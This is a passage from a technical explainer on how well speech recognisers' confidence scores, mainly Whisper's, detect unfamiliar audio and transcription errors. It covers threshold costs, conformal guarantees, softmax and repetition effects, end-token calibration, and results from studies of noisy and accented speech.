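To find the equal-error threshold, a developer needs unfamiliar clips as well as familiar ones, and the result depends on which unfamiliar clips they collect. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the equal-error threshold for French would miss about 20% of the meetings. The meetings' own equal-error threshold would miss 8% but raise more false alarms. Equal error rates are convenient for comparing detectors, but developers rarely have a practical reason to want them, since one kind of mistake may be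 far more common or more serious than the other.

Minimising the expected cost takes both differences into account. Let $\pi$ be the share of clips that are out-of-distribution, and let $C_{\text{miss}}$ and $C_{\text{FA}}$ be the costs of a miss and a false alarm. The average cost per clip at threshold $t$ is

$$\text{cost}(t) = \pi\, C_{\text{miss}}\, P_{\text{miss}}(t) + (1-\pi)\, C_{\text{FA}}\, P_{\text{FA}}(t)$$

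where $P_{\text{miss}}$ and $P_{\text{FA}}$ are the miss and false alarm rates. Suppose a false alarm wastes one minute of a reviewer's time, and a miss costs 20 minutes more than a correct alarm. With the five familiar and five unfamiliar clips from the earlier example, the costs in minutes are:

| Threshold | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Cost if 1% of clips are unfamiliar | Cost if 20% are unfamiliar |
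|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0% | 60% | 0.12 | 2.40 |
| 0.80 | 20% | 20% | 0.24 | 0.96 |
| 0.92 | 60% | 0% | 0.59 | 0.48 |

The best threshold moves from 0.65 to 0.92 even though the detector and the penalties for false alarms and misses stay the same. The equal-error threshold of 0.80 is not the best in either case. Developers often don't know $\pi$ before deployment, and they still have to estimate the miss rate from whatever unfamiliar clips they can find.

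The share of out-of-distribution audio also affects how far a user can trust an alarm. Suppose 100 clips out of 10,000 are out-of-distribution, and a detector catches 80% of them with a 5% false alarm rate. It raises 80 true alarms and 495 false ones, so only 14% of its alarms are right. Lowering the confidence threshold raises that percentage, but the detector then misses more out-of-distribution clips. The next table again assumes bell curves of equal width.

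| False alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 1% | 56 | 99 | 36% |
| 0.1% | 27 | 10 | 73% |

This detector would have to miss more than half of the unfamiliar clips for just over half of its alarms to be correct, and nearly three-quarters of them for 73% to be correct. Having only 14% of alarms correct may still be acceptable if each alarm just sends a clip to a reviewer for a quick listen, since the reviewer would hear 575 clips instead of 10,000. It would be a bad basis for deleting recordings automatically.

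When developers can't quantify the harm from false alarms and misses, they sometimes try several thresholds and compare how well the whole system performs. Deria, Rasheed and colleagues (2026) did this in *Training-Free Speech-Centric Omni Understanding with Frozen VLMs* for a system that passes Whisper's transcripts to a model that processes images and text. When they raised a confidence threshold from 0.65 to 0.75, four of the nine benchmark scores they report for both settings fell by between 0.3 and 0.8 points, and the other five did not change. They conclude that the stricter threshold may reject uncertain but useful speech.

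Their threshold applies to a score that the description of this experiment defines as confidence that speech is present, not to mean confidence. Another part of the paper calls the score transcription confidence, but the system skips transcription when the score is too low. The evidence for an optimum at 0.65 is also weak. Lowering the threshold to 0.60 reduced four scores too, by up to 0.5 points. The largest drop at 0.75, from 35.1 to 34.3, was on the multiple-choice part of a benchmark whose overall score stayed at 38.0. Deria and colleagues ran each benchmark once, and they preferred 0.65 partly because they had seen it suppress spurious text from music more reliably.

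### Guarantees about transcripts

Many users care more about whether they can rely on a transcript than about where the clip came from. Selective prediction serves these users by outputting a transcript only if the system's confidence is at or above a threshold. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020) defines coverage as the share of inputs that the system answers and risk as the error rate on that share. Lowering the threshold increases coverage and usually increases risk.

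*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) traces the theory to a rule that Chow published in 1970. If a transcript has probability $c$ of being right, an error costs $C_{\text{err}}$ and abstaining costs $C_{\text{abs}}$, then accepting it has an expected cost of $(1-c)\,C_{\text{err}}$. Abstaining is cheaper when

$$c < 1 - \frac{C_{\text{abs}}}{C_{\text{err}}}$$

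If an error is 20 times as bad as abstaining, the threshold is 0.95. But mean confidence can't directly replace $c$. A transcript of twenty tokens, each with probability 0.98, has a geometric mean of 0.98, which is above the threshold. Even if those probabilities were perfectly calibrated, the chance that all twenty tokens were right would be only 0.67.

*Grounded in Sound* (2026) applies selective prediction to speech recognition, with mean log probability as the score. It compares recognisers by the number of words they insert, averaged over all levels of coverage, and finds that its training method improves this average. Such an average is useful for choosing between recognisers but doesn't show where to set the threshold. On one set of meeting recordings, the average over all coverage levels improved, but the difference in word error rate at 80% coverage was too uncertain to count as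 an improvement.

Some systems abstain on part of a transcript instead of all of it. *RAS* (2026) describes a version of Whisper that can write a placeholder for a doubtful stretch. *Pisets* highlights doubtful words for the reader, which suggests setting the threshold by how many words a reader is willing to check. Marking about 5% of the words captured 35% of the errors, not counting omitted words.

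Ernez and colleagues sought a guarantee on the word error rate. They used wav2vec 2.0, a recogniser that learns mostly from unlabelled speech, and calibrated it on LibriSpeech's clean test set. Their method outputs a set of candidate transcripts and enlarges it until the error rate meets the target. The set needed 29 candidates on average to guarantee a word error rate below 2% with 80% confidence. The method requires an error measure that never rises as the set grows, so the guarantee presumably applies to the best candidate in the set, which the user still has to identify.

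A conformal guarantee may also cover something other than what the user wants. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) warns that the acceptance thresholds of conformal methods don't generally control the error rate among accepted answers, which is what a reader of transcripts would care about. Guarantees built one token at a time also weaken as the output gets longer. In *Conformal Autoregressive Generation* (2023), a guarantee of $1-\alpha$ at each step becomes $(1-\alpha)^L$ after $L$ steps, so 95% per token falls to 36% over twenty tokens.

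All these guarantees assume that future audio resembles the calibration audio. This assumption matters much more here than in the percentile method, whose guarantee covers only familiar clips and so isn't affected by unfamiliar ones. A limit on transcription errors is meant to cover every clip the system accepts. Unfamiliar audio violates the assumption, so the limit no longer holds for the recordings most likely to be transcribed badly.

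A threshold calibrated on one dataset can miss its target on another, as an experiment on written arithmetic shows. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) calibrated a threshold on one collection of problems to keep the risk of accepting faulty reasoning to 5%, but the risk was 14.8% on a different collection. In the reverse direction, the risk stayed close to the target, so the size of the failure is hard to predict.

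A known correction gives more weight to the calibration examples that resemble the new data. Each example's weight is the ratio of its probability under the new distribution to its probability under the old one (*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, 2026). A developer might be able to estimate that ratio for a gradual change, such as a call centre receiving more calls from mobile phones. If a kind of audio is missing from the calibration set, there are no examples of it to reweight.

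### Moving a threshold to another setting

A threshold fits the scores of one recogniser, run with one group of settings on one kind of recording, so changing any of these can change the threshold's error rates. For example, with the same default settings, Whisper's silence rule failed to remove 72.63% of clips without speech for the small model and 86.88% for large-v3, according to *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026).

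The way a model splits words into tokens also affects the average. Suppose one recogniser writes a surname as a single token with a probability of 0.60. Another splits the same name into three tokens and gives the first 0.60 and the other two 0.99 each, because the beginning of the name makes the rest almost certain. Both give the whole name a probability of about 0.6, but the geometric mean of the token probabilities is 0.60 for the first recogniser and 0.84 for the second. Whisper's English-only and multilingual models use different token vocabularies, so a threshold set on one may be too high or too low for the other, even on the same English clip.

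The threshold probably also differs between languages within one multilingual model, because some languages need more tokens per word and the model is more accurate in some than in others. Radford and colleagues found that the amount of training data in a language predicts Whisper's accuracy on it very well, and most languages had less than 1,000 hours. The score that 5% of clips fall below is therefore unlikely to be the same in English and in a language with a hundredth of the data, though this is an inference from accuracy rather than a measurement of thresholds.

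Decoding settings change the score even when the audio and model stay the same. Beam search looks for text with a high total log probability, while sampling at a high temperature sometimes picks improbable tokens, which lowers the average. Settings can also change what a threshold does. In the expertspec code's efficient mode, which uses only temperature 0, Whisper's limit of −1 triggers no retries and is used only to detect silence.

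Clip length has the most predictable effect, because one bad token lowers the average less in a longer transcript. If one token has a probability of 0.05 and the rest have 0.98, the average log probability is about −0.09 over forty tokens, which easily passes Whisper's limit, but −1.01 over three tokens, which fails it. Averages over few tokens also vary more in general, so a threshold set at a percentile of scores from long audiobook sentences will probably raise too many false alarms on short conversational answers, even if both are in-distribution.

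The usual remedy is to recalibrate for each setting. Ernez and colleagues describe a conformal method that calibrates by category, so that the guarantee holds within each one. Language and clip length would be natural categories for a recogniser. Each category needs at least 19 calibration clips of its own to guarantee a 5% false alarm rate, and several hundred to come reliably close to it. For cases where the setting may change unpredictably, *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) proposes calibrating every setting separately and then using the most cautious threshold for all of them, which for mean confidence would be the lowest. This would keep false alarms at or below the target in every calibrated setting, but it would let more unfamiliar audio through in settings whose own threshold was higher.

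## Why can a decoder be confident about audio it was not trained on?

A threshold catches unfamiliar audio only if the audio lowers the score, but a decoder sometimes gives nearly every token of a wrong transcript a high probability. This happens partly because the softmax and the average both discard information that might have revealed the problem. It also depends on how decoders use the text they have already written and how they learned when to stop, though the evidence for these causes is less direct.

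### The softmax only compares tokens with one another

Raw scores of 5, 3 and 1 for "there", "their" and "they're" gave "there" a probability of 0.867 in the earlier example. Scores of −5, −7 and −9 give exactly the same probability. Adding any constant $c$ to every score multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same amount, which cancels:

$$\frac{e^{s_k+c}}{\sum_v e^{s_v+c}} = \frac{e^{c}\,e^{s_k}}{e^{c}\sum_v e^{s_v}} = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_v e^{s_v}}$$

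If the sound of an engine lowered every token's raw score by ten, confidence would not change. The softmax therefore has no way to indicate that no token fits, unless the vocabulary includes a token for that purpose.

*Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper on language models, attributes the poor performance of probability-based uncertainty measures to this loss of absolute scale. Like *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Evidence* (2025), it uses the raw scores instead and treats the highest ones as amounts of evidence, so three large scores and three small ones can give different results even if their softmax probabilities match. But the usual training objective depends only on the probabilities and doesn't directly teach a network to lower all its raw scores when nothing fits, so their overall level may not mean much.

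The softmax also turns small differences in raw score into large differences in probability, because the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is the exponential of the difference between their scores. With two candidates, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring one a probability of 0.73, a lead of 3 gives 0.95, and a lead of 5 gives 0.993. Hendrycks and Gimpel give this as the reason networks rarely spread their probability evenly on unfamiliar inputs. When they fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, its top probability averaged 91%, compared with 86% for real digits that it misread.

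Even so, the AUROC for detecting that noise was 90%, because most real digits scored higher. The softmax can explain why confidence on a strange input is high in absolute terms, but a miss occurs only when the score is as high as it usually is on familiar audio.

### The text so far can predict the next token

The decoder chooses each token using both the audio $x$ and the text it has already written, $y_{<t}$. Bayes' rule shows how an ideal decoder would combine them:

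$$P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{P(y_t \mid y_{<t})\;P(x \mid y_t, y_{<t})}{\sum_v P(v \mid y_{<t})\;P(x \mid v, y_{<t})}$$

The first factor in the numerator is the probability a language model would give the token from the text alone, and the second is how well the audio fits that token. If the audio fits every candidate token equally badly, the second factor cancels, leaving only the language model's prediction, which may be very confident.

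Suppose a decoder transcribes unfamiliar audio as "Thank you for watching", giving the four tokens probabilities of 0.30, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.95. The geometric mean is 0.70, well above Whisper's limit of about 0.37. Only the first token has a low probability, and the other three are reasonable predictions once the phrase has begun.

The usual explanation for text that Whisper invents is that the decoder relies on its learned knowledge of language when the audio provides little usable information. Zolkepli (2026) argues this in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, and *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) gives a similar account. The invented text provides some indirect evidence. Zolkepli describes it as a limited set of stock phrases that differ by language, and collected 40,891 of them in 100 languages. If the decoder were following the sound,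 different noises should produce more varied text.

Experimental evidence also suggests that decoders fill gaps in the audio with plausible language. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) masked 30% of the audio in a set of recordings and classified the words that each recogniser inserted. For Qwen3-1.7B, whose decoder is a large language model, 54% of the insertions were syntactic completions, which are words that complete a sentence grammatically. A version of wav2vec 2.0 with no language model mostly inserted phonetic garble. This supports the claim that a decoder can predict words from the text so far instead of the audio, but the kind of word inserted doesn't show how probable the decoder rated it. The earlier experiment that removed the recordings from audio-language models is better evidence of confidence, since the models' uncertainty stayed well below the maximum.

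Uncertainty about the input can also be lost before the softmax. At each step, many encoder-decoder networks use attention to weight every part of the input, then pass the weighted average to the decoder. Kumar and Sarawagi (2019), in *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation*, point out that this average doesn't preserve how widely the weights were spread. A decoder whose attention is scattered across the input may therefore produce the same probabilities as one whose attention is focused on the right place.

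Kumar and Sarawagi tested the idea on five translation networks of an older, recurrent design. In four of them, the calibration error was higher at steps where attention was widely spread, for example 13.0% against 9.0% for English to Vietnamese. The fifth showed the opposite, 2.3% against 3.8%, but matched the others when only predictions with probabilities of 0.8 or more were counted. They left out their one Transformer, the design that Whisper also uses, because it has many sets of attention weights and it was unclear how to measure their spread. Applying this result to a modern speech decoder is therefore an inference.

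### Repetition raises the average

Suppose a decoder writes five doubtful tokens, each with a probability of 0.3, and then gets stuck in a loop where every token has a probability of 0.99. After 45 looped tokens, the geometric mean is

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{5\ln 0.3 + 45\ln 0.99}{50}\right) = \exp(-0.129) = 0.88$$

The table shows how the score rises with the length of the loop.

| Looped tokens | Average log probability | Geometric mean | Minimum |
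|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | −0.86 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 10 | −0.41 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| 45 | −0.13 | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| 200 | −0.04 | 0.96 | 0.30 |

Two looped tokens are enough to raise the transcript's average log probability above Whisper's limit of −1. The total log probability falls from −6.02 to −6.47 over the first 45 looped tokens, so the average rises only because the total is divided by more tokens. The lowest token log probability doesn't change, but it could also be low in a good transcript with one unusual name.

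When *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* masked 30% of the audio, the small version of Whisper inserted 51,797 words, 86% of them in repetition loops. Less than 2% of wav2vec 2.0's insertions were repetitive, which suggests that loops come from a decoder that takes its own output as input. But such an autoregressive decoder doesn't always loop. Qwen3-1.7B, a recogniser built on a language model, inserted only 1,353 words, and 3% of them were repetitive. Granite-Speech is also built on a language model, but between 49% and 57% of the insertions from the two sizes tested were repetitive. The paper attributes that difference to Granite-Speech compressing the audio much more before it reaches the decoder.

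Zolkepli measured loops on 1,440 clips in which a sound unit was repeated a known number of times. In the worst 5% of clips, Whisper's turbo version, which has four decoder layers instead of 32, wrote at least 18 times as many repeats as the audio contained. For two versions that another group had fine-tuned on Malay, the corresponding figures were 55 and 73 times. The full large-v3 model still wrote the right number at the 95th percentile. These tests ran without Whisper's retries at higher temperatures, which are partly meant to break loops.

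The table assumes a probability of 0.99 for each looped token. The experiments count repeated words and don't establish this figure, but it is plausible once a phrase has repeated several times. If the probability were only 0.6, the geometric mean after 45 looped tokens would be 0.56.

### Ending at once may be underrated

When a recording contains no speech, the correct output is an empty transcript, which the decoder produces by choosing its end-of-transcript token first. Most speech collections are cut to the parts where someone is talking, so the end token is almost never the correct first choice in training. The decoder may therefore give it too low a score on audio without speech.

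The expected size of the effect follows from Bayes' rule. Let $\pi$ be the share of training clips with an empty transcript. If the network's probabilities are well calibrated and nothing else changes, the end token's lead over text at the first step should shift with

$$\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

The natural log-odds of ending at once are 0 if half the clips are empty and −4.6 if 1% are, so the odds are 99 times lower in the second case. The decoder would then often have to start a phrase, and the text it had already written could keep its confidence high.

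The hypothesis fits Whisper less well, because OpenAI included segments without speech in the training data and trained the model to mark them with a separate no-speech token. It better fits the smaller recognisers that developers often train on Whisper's transcripts after filtering out the bad ones. Zolkepli notes that this filtering removes the clips where Whisper hallucinated text, so the new model's training data contains almost no examples where the correct transcript is empty.

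Research on translation confirms that end tokens can be badly calibrated, but not always in the direction the hypothesis predicts. Kumar and Sarawagi found that their recurrent networks gave the end token too much probability. In one of them, only 60% of the end tokens predicted with a confidence between 0.90 and 0.95 were correct. Their Transformer gave it too little, as the hypothesis would predict for Whisper. However, the Transformer's training objective was designed to discourage very high probabilities, which may partly explain this. These errors also concern where to stop a translation, which is a different decision from whether to write anything at all.

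*The Null Token Knows* (Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It reports that Whisper's end token scores higher on audio without speech than on speech, but often still below some text token. When the researchers retrained only the part of the network that scores the end token, its lead rose with the share of non-speech clips in training. The lead rose by 1.29 for each unit of the log-odds above (95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.65), while the formula predicts 1. The mix of training clips can therefore shift this score in the expected direction, but Borodin and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't establish how the released models got their scores.

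### When the score points the wrong way

The most extreme failure of mean confidence that Malinin and Gales report is in translation. They trained ten models to translate English into German, then gave them French sentences. The models copied much of the French into the output with high confidence, and the AUROC for mean log probability was 18.5%, far worse than guessing.

The familiar sentences also contributed to this result, because even a good model spreads its probability over several valid German translations. A sentence has only one exact copy, so once a model starts copying, each next token is nearly certain.

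Malinin and Gales also isolated the effect of copying by choosing the output themselves. They measured how much probability English-to-French translation models gave to a fixed set of English sentences as output, which was always the wrong language. With the French versions of those sentences as input, the AUROC for mean log probability was 98.4%, and with the German versions it was 99.9%. With the same English sentences as input, it fell to 40.5%, so the score no longer detected the wrong language when the output was a copy of the input.

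Disagreement between the models held up better. The measure that worked best here averages the gap between the ensemble's log probability for a translation $y$ of $L$ tokens and each model's own:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{1}{L}\log\frac{P_{\text{ens}}(y)}{P_m(y)}$$

If every model copies a token with a probability of 0.95, that token adds nothing to the disagreement sum. If one of two models gives it 0.9 and the other 0.1, their average is 0.5 and the token adds 0.51 to the sum, which is then divided by length. The table compares mean log probability with disagreement measured on either the best translation alone or the best five.

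| Models | Input instead of English | Mean log probability | Disagreement, best translation | Disagreement, best five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | French | 18.5% | 70.9% | 79.6% |
| English to German | German | 28.7% | 76.0% | 89.2% |
| English to French | French | 33.4% | 84.8% | 94.8% |
| English to French | German | 6.9% | 39.2% | 67.8% |

Disagreement is useful here because it leaves out uncertainty that all the models share, such as the choice between good translations, and can increase when copying breaks down. Malinin and Gales think that the models differ sharply on the occasional token they fail to copy, and that this is why disagreement detected French better without the division by length, at 87.7% instead of 79.6%. But the French sentences averaged 32.1 words and the English ones 27.0, so some of that gain may come from longer sentences having larger totals. With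 German input, removing the division made the result slightly worse.

The last row of the table shows that disagreement between models can also fail. Malinin and Gales suggest that models trained on English and French copied German so strongly that their disagreement became unreliable. Training more models doesn't help much if they have all learned the same shortcut.

A speech recogniser can't copy its input, because the input is sound and the output is text. Mean confidence also detected French speech almost perfectly in the audiobook recognisers. The translation result still matters for speech because it shows that mean confidence depends on how predictable the output is. A stock phrase or a repeated loop of words is also very predictable and could raise the score in a similar way, though probably not often enough to push the AUROC for a whole collection below 50%.

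All of these failures can happen without anyone trying to fool the detector. An adversary who controls the audio may also be able to control the confidence score, so high confidence alone is not a sufficient security check.

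## How often does noisy or shifted speech get a high score?

In one experiment, more than 20% of the tokens Whisper produced in the loudest noise were wrong but had probabilities of 0.7 or higher. In mild noise, the share was 5%. These overconfident errors are the most harmful kind of miss. Most studies of noisy, accented or conversational speech report errors but not how many unfamiliar clips would pass a given confidence threshold.

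### Whisper in rising noise

In *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, Huo, Zhang and Tang tested Whisper's English-only medium model on 400 sentences from a hearing test. They mixed each sentence with noise at 29 levels, from a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 10 decibels, where the speech is clearly louder, down to −18, where the noise has about 63 times the power of the speech. The noise had the average pitch range and rhythm of speech but contained no words, so the decoder had nothing else to transcribe.

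| SNR | Overconfident errors, share of all tokens | Calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 dB | 5.0% | 4.1% |
| 0 to 5 dB | 5.0% | 3.6% |
| −5 to 0 dB | 5.1% | 3.8% |
| −10 to −5 dB | 8.1% | 5.7% |
| −15 to −10 dB | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| −18 to −15 dB | 22.4% | 24.0% |

The word error rate began to climb steeply below 0 dB, where the noise was louder than the speech, but the calibration error stayed fairly stable until somewhere between −5 and −10 dB. Between those points, the decoder's confidence fell roughly in line with its accuracy. In heavier noise, confidence fell more slowly than accuracy. From −18 to −5 dB, 11.1% of all tokens were overconfident errors.

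Even in mild noise, where the score was well calibrated, it wasn't good at picking out wrong tokens. The equal error rate was about 25% at the highest SNRs and only slightly worse, 28.8%, between −18 and −5 dB. Overconfident errors therefore probably increased largely because there were more errors of every kind.

Before counting, Huo and colleagues removed transcripts that looked like obvious hallucinations because they had a low average log probability, a high no-speech probability or a suspicious compression ratio. They don't report how many they removed. Removing the transcripts with low averages makes the confidence score look worse than it was, because a threshold on mean confidence would have caught them. But if the compression test removed repetitive loops, which can have high averages, that makes the score look better.

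The token figures also can't be converted into a miss rate for whole clips. The overconfident errors might be scattered across clips whose other tokens score low, and mean confidence would then catch many of those clips. Or the errors might be concentrated in a few clips that score high throughout, which mean confidence would miss.

### Better calibration, similar detection

Huo and colleagues tried to correct the confidence scores with temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a temperature. Whisper's retries also do this, but here it only adjusts the confidence. A temperature of 2 would lower the probability of "there" in the earlier example from 0.867 to 0.67. The order of the candidates stays the same, so the correction can run after transcription without changing the text.

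Lowering every token's confidence would also change scores that were already accurate. Huo and colleagues therefore trained one small network to identify tokens that were probably overconfident errors, and another to choose a temperature for each of those tokens. The networks used the decoder's probabilities, the raw scores of the top five candidates, the token's identity and position, and a summary of the first three seconds of sound. For comparison, the researchers tried a simpler correction that used one temperature for each noise level, which had to be known in advance. The table gives the results between −18 and −5 dB.

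| Correction | Calibration error (ECE) | Overconfident errors | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 11.1% | 28.8% |
| One temperature per noise level | 8.2% | 9.0% | 27.4% |
| Selected tokens only | 3.6% | 6.6% | 27.8% |

The selective method cut the calibration error by 58% but lowered the equal error rate by only one percentage point. The simpler correction barely improved calibration, yet its equal error rate was slightly lower than the selective method's.

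This can happen because the equal error rate depends only on the order of the scores. Only about three in ten of the tokens that the first network flagged were overconfident errors. Suppose it flags ten tokens that all score 0.9, of which seven are right and three are wrong. Lowering all ten scores to 0.7 makes the group perfectly calibrated, but the three wrong tokens still have the same score as the seven right ones. The seven right tokens now also rank below any unflagged wrong token that scores 0.8.

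The selective method also made calibration worse in moderate noise (−5 to 0 dB), where the calibration error doubled from 3.8% to 7.6%, although the share of overconfident errors fell from 5.1% to 3.8%. The method probably lowered the confidence of too many correct tokens because Huo and colleagues had trained it only on speech at −5 dB or below. In the heaviest noise, it cut the share of overconfident errors from 22.4% to 10.2%, but the calibration error was still 13.5%. Huo and colleagues trained and tested the method on the same kind of artificial noise, so it may work less well on a passing lorry or a second speaker.

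### When the most confident transcripts are among the worst

Trusting only the highest scores doesn't always avoid these errors. *Boosting ASR Robustness via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning with Audio-Text Semantic Rewards* (Fang, Xie and Liu, 2026) reports a test in which Whisper-tiny transcribed LibriSpeech's harder test set with artificial hiss added. The 100 clips with the highest confidence had a word error rate of 83.61%, compared with 45.06% for the full set with what appears to be the same noise. Clips chosen at random should have had roughly the average error rate, so selecting by high confidence was worse than ignoring confidence altogether.

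It is unclear how far this result applies to other models and audio. Whisper-tiny has 39 million parameters, compared with about 1.5 billion in the large versions, and the 100 clips came from one test set with one kind of noise. Fang and colleagues also don't explain how they calculated confidence. If they averaged over tokens, transcripts that repeat the same words over and over could have ranked highest. If they used the total log probability, the ranking would have favoured short transcripts, including those where the decoder had skipped most of the speech.

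The error rate also doesn't show how many of the 100 transcripts were bad. Suppose each clip contains 20 words, and 90 of the transcripts have an error rate of 20%. If the other ten get every spoken word right but each add 140 repeated words, the overall error rate is 88%. A few extreme failures could therefore explain the whole result, and a separate check for repetition would probably catch them.

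Fang and colleagues used the same 100 clips to test methods that adapt a recogniser to each recording during use, without a correct transcript. One of these, SUTA, adjusts the model to make its predictions more certain. This helps if the most probable word is right, but it reinforces the mistake if the decoder narrowly prefers "word" when the speaker said "world". SUTA raised the word error rate on the confident clips to 122.37%.

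Other adaptation methods did better on these clips. SGEM, which also reduces the model's uncertainty but works on whole sequences, lowered the error rate to 63.00%, so using the model's uncertainty isn't always harmful. Fang and colleagues' method lowered the error rate to 45.17%. It generates several candidate transcripts and scores them with a separate network that compares text with audio.

SUTA did much less damage on larger sets of recordings. Averaged over eight everyday noises, Whisper-tiny's error rate was 32.71% without SUTA and 32.27% with it. The effect varied widely between noises. SUTA reduced the error rate from 40.77% to 33.75% for noise from neighbours but increased it from 36.85% to 40.12% for a babble of voices. On English spoken with six foreign accents, SUTA raised the average error rate slightly, from 32.11% to 32.59%.

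Across a full range of recordings, transcripts with higher confidence usually have fewer errors. *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (2025) found a moderate to strong correlation between higher mean confidence and lower word error rate in every recogniser it tested. For single words, confidence correlated only weakly to moderately with correctness.

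*Audio LLMs Know When They Can't Hear You* (2026) gives further evidence that the score can remain useful when conditions change. It sorted recordings into classes by how accurately a model could transcribe them, then tested how well various signals predicted the class. The average token probability from Qwen, an audio-language model, predicted the right class for 69.24% of recordings in familiar conditions and 68.33% with unseen speech, interference and room acoustics. Even the exact signal-to-noise ratio did worse, at 65.14% and 60.85%. Still, the token probability predicted the wrong class for nearly a third of recordings.

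### Do larger models make fewer confident errors?

None of these studies measured how often different sizes of the same recogniser make overconfident errors on the same audio. Larger models usually make fewer errors, which should reduce the number of confident ones, but the remaining errors may be harder to detect. Suppose a small model gets 40% of tokens wrong and assigns high confidence to a quarter of those errors, while a large model gets 10% wrong and assigns high confidence to half. Overconfident errors fall from 10% of tokens to 5%, but each error is twice as likely to pass a confidence check.

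*Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on how hallucination changes with model size. It tested about 20 recognisers on up to 1,000 clips from each of several sources. A language model, GPT-4o mini, compared each transcript with the reference and classed it as a hallucination if it contained invented content or badly distorted the meaning. The table gives the share of transcripts classed as hallucinations for four sizes of Whisper.

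| Whisper model | Audiobooks | Meetings | Home recordings | Air traffic control | Accented speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 1.7% | 26.3% | 41.9% | 63.9% | 50.6% |
| Small (English-only) | 0.3% | 13.7% | 19.7% | 29.2% | 6.4% |
| Medium | 0.4% | 12.2% | 16.2% | 18.2% | 3.1% |
| Large | 0.1% | 12.9% | 15.8% | 18.5% | 2.5% |

Most of the improvement came between the tiny and medium models. The rates hardly changed from medium to large, and with samples of this size the differences could easily be chance. The gap between audiobooks and the other sources was much larger. Atwany and colleagues measured how far each source was from LibriSpeech by comparing a network's internal representations of the two. Hallucination increased with this distance, with a correlation of 0.91. Noise designed to mislead a recogniser had an even stronger effect, and the large model hallucinated on 55.7% of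 those clips.

If GPT-4o mini's judgments are right, at most 12.9% of the large model's meeting transcripts are confident hallucinations, and the true share is lower if some of the hallucinations had low scores. But GPT-4o mini agreed with a human annotator on only 60% of a sample chosen for its high error rates, while two humans agreed on 71%. Its instructions also classed repetitive nonsense as a different type of error, so the hallucination rate leaves out many of the looped transcripts that are most likely to get a high average score.

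Larger models don't always make fewer errors on accented speech. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Whisper small inserted extra words equal to 3.22% of the reference words on 511 clips of Indian-accented English, compared with 1.53% for medium and 9.62% for large-v3. Large-v3 also had a higher overall word error rate than the small model on these clips (19.0% against 17.6%), although it was the most accurate of the three across all accents. Its insertion rate on US accents was only 0.96%. Five recognisers that use large language models as decoders had insertion rates below 3.1% on the Indian-accented clips.

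About 213 of large-v3's 495 inserted words were in repetitive loops, and about ten clips could account for all of them. Size is also not the only difference between large-v3 and the two smaller models. For example, large-v3 divides the sound into 128 frequency bands, while they use 80. The experiment didn't record confidence, so it can't show whether a threshold would have caught these transcripts.

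The most direct evidence on a large model's confidence comes from *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation* (Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues, 2025). They scored each word in Whisper-large's transcripts by the probability of its least probable token and tested how well the scores separated wrong words from right ones.

| Test set | Word error rate | AUROC for wrong words |
|---|---|---|
| Common Voice (crowd-sourced English) | 10.1% | 86.2% |
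| LibriSpeech, harder set | 5.3% | 80.9% |
| LibriSpeech, clean set | 2.6% | 78.3% |
| FLEURS (read English) | 6.3% | 76.4% |
| VoxPopuli (parliamentary English) | 7.1% | 73.6% |
| CHiME-6 (dinner-party conversation) | 25.5% | 69.4% |
| Portuguese audiobooks | 7.9% | 79.4% |
| Italian audiobooks | 17.7% | 72.8% |
| French audiobooks | 8.6% | 71.1% |

Confidence was least useful on the dinner-party recordings, where Whisper-large made the most errors. On the other datasets, lower error rates didn't reliably go with better error detection. Whisper made about a quarter as many errors on clean audiobooks as on Common Voice, but its confidence scores were worse at identifying those errors. Similarly, *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores* compared recognisers and found that the strength of the link between confidence and accuracy didn't depend on a recogniser's average error rate.

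If the scores for right and wrong words followed bell curves of equal width, the equal error rate would be about 29% on clean audiobooks and 36% on the dinner parties. Both are worse than the roughly 25% that Huo and colleagues found for the medium model in mild noise. The comparison is rough because the recordings differed and one experiment scored words while the other scored tokens, but it provides no evidence that the large model's mistakes are easier to detect.

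Whisper's training data included a fair amount of French, Italian and Portuguese, so these results are weak evidence about the many languages with much less data. Whisper makes more errors in those languages, but it is still unclear how often those errors get high confidence scores.

Training on the same kind of recording doesn't guarantee reliable scores either. Jia and Van hamme fine-tuned a recogniser on the CHiME-6 dinner parties and tested it on other recordings from the same collection. Its token confidence had an AUROC of 78.4% for detecting wrong tokens and a calibration error of 13.63%, compared with the 8.6% that Huo and colleagues measured for Whisper in heavy noise. Since the recogniser had been trained on similar recordings, at least some of the unreliability must come from how hard the dinner parties are to transcribe.

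## Does confidence catch audio that contains no speech?

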